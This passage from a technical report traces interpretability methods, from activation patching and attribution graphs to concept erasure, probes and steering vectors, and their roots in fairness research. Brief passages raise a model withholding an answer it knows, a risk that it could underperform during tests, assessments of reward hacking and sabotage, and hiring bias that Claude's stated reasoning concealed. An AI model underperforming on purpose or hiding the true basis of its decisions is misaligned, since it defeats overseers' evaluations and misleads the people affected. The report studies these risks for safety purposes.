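If a response has a probability of 0.6 with the token in place and 0.06 without that information, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The method gets the 0.06 by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how likely it is to fill the gap. Unlikely replacements therefore have little effect, which avoids much of the problem with strange artificial inputs. The method needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get when the model runs locally but not through a chatbot. Shilpika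 and colleagues tried it on eight models and seven prompts. They present the score, which is about the probabilities of texts, as a way to find the unstable parts of a response, and they don't claim that it describes the model's "decision process".

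## Attribution moves from inputs to internal components, 2020 to 2026

Circuit researchers mostly wanted to know which of a model's internal parts, rather than which input words, produced a given output. From 2020 on, they ran experiments to find out. When the experiments became too slow for large models, they applied gradient formulas that others had written for pixels and words to the model's internal parts.

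Each layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, contains several attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. The heads move information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream.

### A test for gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to identify which parts of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, carried its gender stereotypes. They thought the usual tools could not do this. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect some piece of information in a model's activations, may find gender information that the model never uses. Saliency methods typically score the input words rather than the model's internal components.

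In one worked example, a language model completes two prompts that differ by one word. After "The nurse said that", it gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14, where an unbiased model would score 1. After "The man said that", the ratio is 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1, which is more than 90 times as high.

The design is the same as in the surname swap, and Vig and colleagues connect it to two ideas from fairness research. Counterfactual fairness requires a prediction to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute such as gender changes. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, and here the two sentences represent the people.

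The new step was to change the inside of the model and leave the text alone. Vig and colleagues ran the "nurse" prompt but set one component, such as a single attention head, to the value it takes for the "man" prompt. If the ratio then rises from 0.14 towards 13.1, some of the gender information reaches the output through that head. They call the relative change the indirect effect. With y for the ratio and z for the component,

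$$\text{indirect effect of } z = \frac{y(\text{nurse prompt, with } z \text{ from the man prompt})}{y(\text{nurse prompt})} - 1$$

If a head doubled the ratio to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1. The opposite experiment measures the direct effect by changing the word but holding the component at its old value.

Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A statistician would want to separate the drug's own effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug in a trial, but researchers can run the same network on both prompts and combine the runs as they like.

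The effects were concentrated in a few places. On sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Among neurons, the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer. When Vig and colleagues ran the experiment on a network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps, the pattern disappeared.

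### Activation patching

Alignment researchers now call this procedure activation patching. Neel Nanda, who worked on it in Anthropic's interpretability team in early 2022, gives a history of it in his technical post *Attribution Patching* and names the gender-bias study as the earliest work of this sort he had seen. He had first come across the technique in a later paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and others on how GPT models recall facts, so the link from fairness research to his work is documented but partly indirect.

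Nanda's main example uses two prompts:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary".
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which it continues with "John".

The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Patching then works as follows:

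1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen layer and token, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the run finish and record how far the metric moved towards "Mary".
4. Repeat for every other layer and token.

When Nanda patched the residual stream in the early layers, the answer changed only when the patch was at the second mention of a name, the one place where the prompts differ. In layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, "to", and stayed there. Those two layers therefore moved information about who was giving the bag from the name to the last token.

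The choice of prompts limits what an experiment like this can find. The next word should be a name in both of Nanda's prompts, so patching between them can't show how the model determines that the next word should be a name. The results also depend on the direction of patching. If the model needs both components A and B to produce the right output, patching the clean value of A into the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run makes the output wrong. If either component is enough alone, the results are reversed. GPT-2 small also has backup heads that take over when researchers disable certain others, which can make an important head look unimportant.

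Patching lets researchers run the kind of experiment on internal components that Sundararajan and colleagues lacked when they turned to axioms. It also uses two ordinary sentences as inputs, while LIME and SHAP generate artificial ones. However, the patched run mixes internal states from both sentences, and there may be no single text that would produce that combination.

Activation patching counts as an adaptation of fairness testing. It still uses matched pairs of inputs, but most of its later users wanted to locate the mechanism behind any kind of behaviour, and few were looking for discrimination. The theory of mediation came from outside fairness testing, chiefly from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

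### From patching to a gradient formula

Each patch requires its own run of the model. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching every neuron takes far more. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Lieberum, Nanda and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

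Nanda credits Chris Olah with suggesting a gradient-based approximation. Olah had distinguished circuits from saliency maps, but within two years of his first circuits article, his team was using a saliency calculation to find circuits.

The derivation is short. Let f(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a, with everything else in the corrupted run left alone. Patching measures f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted) exactly. A straight line through the corrupted point, with the slope of f at that point, gives the estimate

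$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \times \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the software does this for each number and adds up the results. Nanda calls the method attribution patching. One forward pass on each prompt provides all the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four runs of the model, or 1/30,000 of the 120,000.

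The estimate is exact only if f is a straight line. Suppose the metric is a², the corrupted activation is 1 and the clean activation is 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope of a² at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, half the true change.

In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the approximation was good for the outputs of attention heads and poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed about a token so far, and a linear approximation is inaccurate for such a large change. The model also rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each use, so making an activation larger in its existing direction has no effect on what follows. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, even when the information is essential. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses, which real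 patching can then test.

### Better circuits from poor estimates

A circuit consists of components and the connections, or edges, between them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied Nanda's formula to edges and kept those with the largest scores, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The paper compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that goes through a network and removes each edge that real patching shows to be unimportant.

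Syed and colleagues tested whether each method could recover circuits that people had already worked out by hand for three tasks: the John-and-Mary sentences, completing the documentation of a computer program, and naming a year later than a given one. EAP came first on two of the three and needed much less computation. They point out that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success.

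They then compared EAP's scores with real patching on the documentation task, which uses a small four-layer model. The R² was only 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the true effects, and they were typically about twice the true size. The a² example can show why if we patch in the other direction, from clean to corrupted, as Syed and colleagues did. At the clean value of 3 the slope is 6, so the estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 6 = −12, while the true effect is −8. They found a curve of this shape for the edges with the most exaggerated scores.

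A method can find the right edges even if its scores are inaccurate, because it only needs to rank the important edges near the top. In the John-and-Mary task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, since the combination did better than EAP alone.

This makes underrating a component a much worse error than overrating it. Real patching will expose an overrated component, but nobody will check an important one that the approximation has scored near zero. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses and proposed a fix for each.

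The first cause is that attention weights barely respond to small changes when they are near zero or one. The gradient there is close to zero, even though switching to the other prompt may move the weight from 0.01 to 0.9. Integrated gradients had addressed the same fault in scores for inputs. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

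The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the negative part by a ninth, the estimate is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, and the method misses the neuron. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and to average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the negative part gives an estimate of 1.00. In a 12-layer network with this one indirect route, the formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09, which is close to the true effect.

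AtP* is attribution patching with both remedies. Kramár and colleagues tested it on models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, measuring how many runs it took to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components together, and AtP* usually did better still. The remedy for cancellation mattered less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt. AtP* may still miss some components, so they also patched random subsets of the low-scoring ones to estimate how large an effect it could have overlooked.

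### The return of integrated gradients

In 2017, Avanti Shrikumar's group scored an input token by multiplying the difference between its embedding and a baseline embedding by the gradient. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call the formula for edge attribution patching (EAP) "essentially identical". EAP uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline and scores connections inside the model instead of input tokens.

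Gradient times input therefore counts as adapted under the "same mathematics, new object" test. The evidence that attribution patching descends from it is weaker than the resemblance suggests. Nanda mentions integrated gradients and other work on attribution but says he had found nothing that used gradients to approximate patching, and Kramár and colleagues trace the straight-line estimate to two papers from 2016 and 2017, which they cite alongside his. The origin of the next step is clear, because Hanna and colleagues took the repair directly from Sundararajan and colleagues.

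Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average along the path between the two prompts. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial z_v}$$

where z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. Without subscripts, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and L is the loss, which is the metric with its sign reversed. The software blends the embeddings in m steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

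In the a² example, the five blends put the activation at 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. The slopes there are 2.8, 3.6, 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0. Multiplying their average, 4.4, by the distance of 2 gives 8.8, which is much closer to the true 8 than the single gradient's 4. This estimate is too high because each blend lies at the end of its fifth of the path, where the slope is steepest. Ten blends would give 8.4.

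Averaging also makes usable a popular metric that compares all of the model's output probabilities before and after a patch. Before any patch, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the difference is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero, whereas averaging uses gradients on the blended inputs, which are not zero.

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. They kept the circuit's edges, replaced the activations on all the others with values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

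$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit's score} - \text{score on corrupted prompts}}{\text{full model's score} - \text{score on corrupted prompts}}$$

If the full model scores 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of 5/6, or about 0.83. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the aim was to reach 0.85 with 1 to 2% of them.

| Task for GPT-2 small | Faithfulness of the circuits |
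|---|---|
| John and Mary | EAP and EAP-IG both level off at about 0.6; real patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Real patching leads up to 500 edges; the other two still exceed 0.8 |
| Later year | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a given capital | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Singular or plural verb | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's work |
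| Category of a given thing ("diamonds, and other") | With 2,000 edges, the best version of EAP-IG is fully faithful and EAP about halfway |

EAP failed on the verbs largely because it missed a single edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP, and little else in the circuit could work without it. Before this paper, researchers had often judged such methods by how many components the circuits they found shared with a known circuit. EAP did well on that measure, so a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to perform the task.

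EAP-IG never did worse than EAP on a task's own metric, but the results do not show that it can replace patching. On the John-and-Mary task, it did no better than EAP. On the last task, it outperformed patching, which Hanna and colleagues treat as a reason for caution because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that hurt the full model's performance. EAP-IG's estimates for individual edges were not consistently more accurate than EAP's, but it was better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges.

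The gender-bias task in the table comes from Vig and colleagues, whose code generated the sentences. They used the sentences to measure a harm in 2020, and the 2024 paper used them as one of six tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. Yonatan Belinkov worked on both papers.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Attention heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features, which people then try to interpret. A feature here is a learned pattern of activity inside the model, such as one that represents Texas, rather than an input column in a loan table.

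Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer and learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from that layer onwards, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens the original predicted easily or got wrong.

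Half is too few for explaining a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values on that prompt.

Freezing removes the curves from the connections between features. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

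$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} is the gradient of t's input with respect to a_s, with the frozen parts held constant. This is gradient times input again, applied between two internal features. If a source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the target's input, and all the contributions add up to the target's total. Each feature still has a threshold that this total must pass before the feature becomes active.

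Flat stretches and curvature cannot distort these sums, as they did the earlier estimates. The sums are correct for the replacement model, but the original model may reach the same output in a different way.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and then to the output. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym.

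A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The software prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges usually remain, and a person then groups similar features to make the diagram readable.

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by altering a feature in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. These results are better support than saliency maps had in 2017, because the test uses the original model and could have failed. The test is still a looser standard than Hanna's faithfulness score, since a change in the predicted direction may be the wrong size.

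Frozen attention is the most serious gap, because the graph shows which information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the method leaves out. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. Each graph covers a single prompt, while the replacement model's weights apply to all prompts but are often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another.

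### Relevance propagation inside language models

Layer-wise relevance propagation dates from 2015 and began as a way to explain image classifiers. It treats the output as a quantity of credit and passes that credit back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In the simplest version, a unit divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit with a credit of 5, they receive 3 and 2.

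Plain gradients do not preserve the total credit in a transformer. When the network multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the gradient with respect to each number is the other number, so gradient times input gives each of them 12, for a total of 24 instead of 12. Relevance propagation halves the gradient at each multiplication, so each number gets 6. Rescaling causes the opposite problem. Dividing either 5 or 10 by its own size gives 1, so the gradient is zero and the credit disappears. If the software treats the divisor as the constant 5, the gradient is 1/5 and the credit is 5 × 1/5 = 1.

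Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put these rules into attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, keeps Nanda's formula and replaces the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation:

$$(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \rho$$

where ρ is that coefficient. The cost is still two forward passes and one backward pass. Two of the four authors belong to a machine-learning group in Berlin and had already published on explainable AI, and Nanda is a third, so the link between the two fields here is a matter of record.

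They compared both approximations with real patching on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts, using eight models with up to 7 billion weights. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for Nanda's version and 0.956 for the new method. The new method also did much better on the residual stream, where Nanda's version had done badly, but the gains were smaller for attention outputs. On circuits of sparse autoencoder features in a very small model, it was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps and needed much less computation.

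Unlike gradients, relevance propagation requires someone to choose suitable rules for each type of layer. The experiments used matched prompts and single-token answers, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on free-form text, which is what people mostly want from a language model.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently developed the same method and used it to question whether circuit research needs learned features. They work at the nonprofit research lab Transluce and at Stanford University, and include Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

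Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on singular and plural verbs. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, this size gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and outperformed it in almost every setting, though not for sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used a simplified model only to compute the scores and tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so their faithfulness figures do not depend on the simplified model being accurate.

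Part of the improvement came from a simpler change. Earlier studies had treated an MLP's outputs as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values one step earlier, before the MLP mixes them together, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also repeated an Anthropic case study built on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital, which matched the groups Anthropic had found using learned features in a different model. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Turning down a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. The group for the general idea of a state had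 no such effect, so a convincing description does not guarantee a causal role.

A few hundred neurons are still too many for a person to read comfortably, so later in 2026 the same researchers introduced ADAG, which traces and describes circuits automatically.

RelP's rules and Anthropic's attribution graphs both hold attention weights and rescaling factors constant, and Arora and colleagues describe them as versions of the same idea. The similarity looks more like convergence than borrowing, because Ameisen and colleagues credit the freezing of attention to earlier circuit research, and Nanda had independently suggested treating the rescaling factors as constants. RelP explicitly builds on the 2015 relevance propagation method. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients therefore both count as adapted, each with a direct citation to the original.

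### Use on frontier models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 or other small open models, partly because they require activations and gradients that companies do not share with outsiders. Anthropic can run such experiments on its own models. In an August 2025 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, its researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that this was a problem for grown-ups, although it answered correctly without the instruction. The researchers used attribution graphs to propose a circuit that contributes to this change. The behavior matters for alignment because a model that can withhold an answer to suit a role could also withhold one during a test.

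In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card that lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods the company "experimented with" as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The assessment also covered reward hacking, the ability to sabotage, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. The wording suggests that the graphs supplemented those tests. This report has no record of another developer using attribution graphs in a release decision.

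## Concept directions: from removing gender bias to monitoring and steering models, 2016 to 2026

People reading an attribution graph have to work out what each learned feature represents. Another line of research starts with a human concept, such as gender or dishonesty, and looks for a direction for it in the model's activation space. Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along that direction, remove that component, or add more of it. Fairness researchers were measuring and removing gender this way in 2016, and in 2026 Google was using the measuring step to detect misuse of Gemini, its frontier model.

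### The gender direction in word embeddings

In 2016, language software commonly used word embeddings that gave each word one fixed list of numbers, regardless of context. The differences between these lists can represent relationships. For instance, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives roughly that result. They mainly studied a popular embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word.

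To find the gender direction, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and computed the single direction that best accounted for the ten differences. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, the gender component of a word w is the projection w·g, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Debiasing removes this component and rescales the word to length 1:

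$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Suppose each word has only two numbers and the gender direction g is (1, 0). "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying two words' matching numbers and adding the results also measures how similar the words are, so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Removing the gender component from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1. "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 with both "she" and "he".

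Words such as "queen" keep their gender component because gender is part of their meaning. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues had the software generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten people whether each one was stereotyped. A majority said yes for 19% of the analogies before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased version completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

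### The bias that remained

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affected the distances between neutral words. "Receptionist", for example, was closer to "softball" than to "football". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this effect remained after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, leaving out words gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased versions into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

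The subtraction changes a word's distance to "he" and "she" but leaves most other distances nearly the same, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". In the two-number example, the subtraction would not change a third number that was high for stereotypically female jobs. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Their figures are for the most stereotyped words, and the effect is presumably weaker for other words, but a program that screens CVs could learn to favour men from the stereotyped ones.

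### Erasure methods and their guarantees

Gonen and Goldberg then helped to develop a stronger method, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

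On word embeddings, ten rounds of the method reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions reduced it only to 80.7%. A small neural network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy, because the method protects only against linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that even when gender is hidden across a whole dataset, it may still be recoverable within a subgroup, such as nurses.

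Repeated removal also makes the vectors less useful for other purposes. INLP was tested on a classifier that used vectors from BERT, an early Google transformer, to predict people's professions from about 393,000 short biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors gave protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other words' vectors less.

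In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose, Shauli Ravfogel and others proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean vector. The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's mean, so groups with equal means have equal average scores. Under the usual measures of error, any variation around that average can only make the predictions worse.

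LEACE therefore makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together (the formula assumes that Σ has an inverse). If the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, Σ cancels out. What remains is the subtraction from 2016, with δ as the direction and μ as the starting point.

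The guarantee of "perfect erasure" holds whenever the two groups have equal means, but the vectors can still reveal gender. Suppose each person's vector is a single number, 0 for every man and −1, −1 and 2 for three women. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds, yet squaring the number separates the men from the women perfectly. Ranking people by the original number also puts a man above a woman in two pairs out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that ranking people by a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal. This matters for hiring, where employers often rank applicants.

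Removing the gender information that linear classifiers can use does not ensure fair decisions. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by only two points. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

*LEACE* also uses erasure to find out what language models rely on. Removing linear information about parts of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Concept erasure counts as adapted because this work uses the mathematics of debiasing to explain a model. The descent is easy to trace, since *LEACE* cites Bolukbasi and colleagues and Ravfogel worked on both erasure papers.

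### TCAV

Been Kim, who also worked on the tests of saliency maps, led a separate effort to find directions for concepts in image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It can show, for instance, whether a network's "zebra" label depends on stripes:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
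2. Run both sets through the network and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the "zebra" logit rises as the activation moves along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

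The quantity in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where f(x) is the picture's activation and h computes the logit from it. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so stripes push this picture towards "zebra". If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, neither of which was trained to label gender or race, they found that the concept "female" was relevant to the label "apron" and that a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball".

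To test TCAV against a known answer, they also trained networks on pictures with printed captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. TCAV scores closely matched the result. Fifty people shown saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

One weakness of the score is that it counts only whether each S is positive, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. Another is that the vector may represent something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, when the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

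### Probes and steering vectors

The first three steps of TCAV amount to training a linear probe, an idea that Kim and colleagues take from a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. A probe stops there and uses the direction to classify new activations. Steering changes the activation instead, usually by adding a multiple of the direction at some layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

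Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. If a model's average activation is (2, 1) on honest statements and (0, 1) on dishonest ones, v is (2, 0). With α at 0.5, steering moves an activation of (0.5, 3) to (1.5, 3).

| Method | Source of the direction | What researchers do with it |
|---|---|---|
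| Gender debiasing | Differences within word pairs | Remove the component along it |
| TCAV | Linear classifier, concept against random pictures | Measure how the output responds to a tiny step along it |
| Linear probe | Linear classifier, labelled examples | Measure how far a new activation lies along it |
| Steering vector | Difference in mean activations between contrasting texts | Take a large step along it and observe the behaviour |

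TCAV uses a gradient to estimate an effect that steering produces directly, much as attribution patching uses one to estimate the effect of activation patching.

Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model uses a description of a trait to write some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. The researchers run the model under each kind of instruction and subtract one mean activation from the other. They use the resulting vector to track the trait during conversation or training and to strengthen or weaken it.

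A direction that works for monitoring a model may fail for steering it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect when a model was about to give a false answer, then tried to correct the answer by steering along the same directions. The correction failed in all seven models. Detection worked, but the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a signal in all except the smallest models. Gonen and Goldberg had similarly found that a direction that measured gender bias well did not control it.

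Work on concept directions follows two lines that seldom cite each other. One runs from gender debiasing through INLP to LEACE, and the other from Alain and Bengio's probes to TCAV. The TCAV paper does not cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper on gender debiasing, although both cite Tomas Mikolov's earlier work on word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe also see the influence of word-vector arithmetic in steering vectors.

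Researchers have not always acknowledged earlier work. In 2023, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others published a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the GPT-2 gender-bias study, called the paper important but said it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Steering counts as adapted from this family of methods, but there is only weak evidence that it came from fairness research in particular.

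### Hiring decisions by language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic applied concept directions to discrimination again. They asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview, using real CVs from information technology workers. They changed the names on the CVs to signal race and gender, the same method as the earlier surname swap. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate.

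With simple prompts, these instructions kept the bias close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

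The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the four open models. For each layer, they computed the mean activation for each group, using short machine-written scenarios from an earlier Anthropic study. They subtracted one mean from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two group means along u. During the hiring task, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

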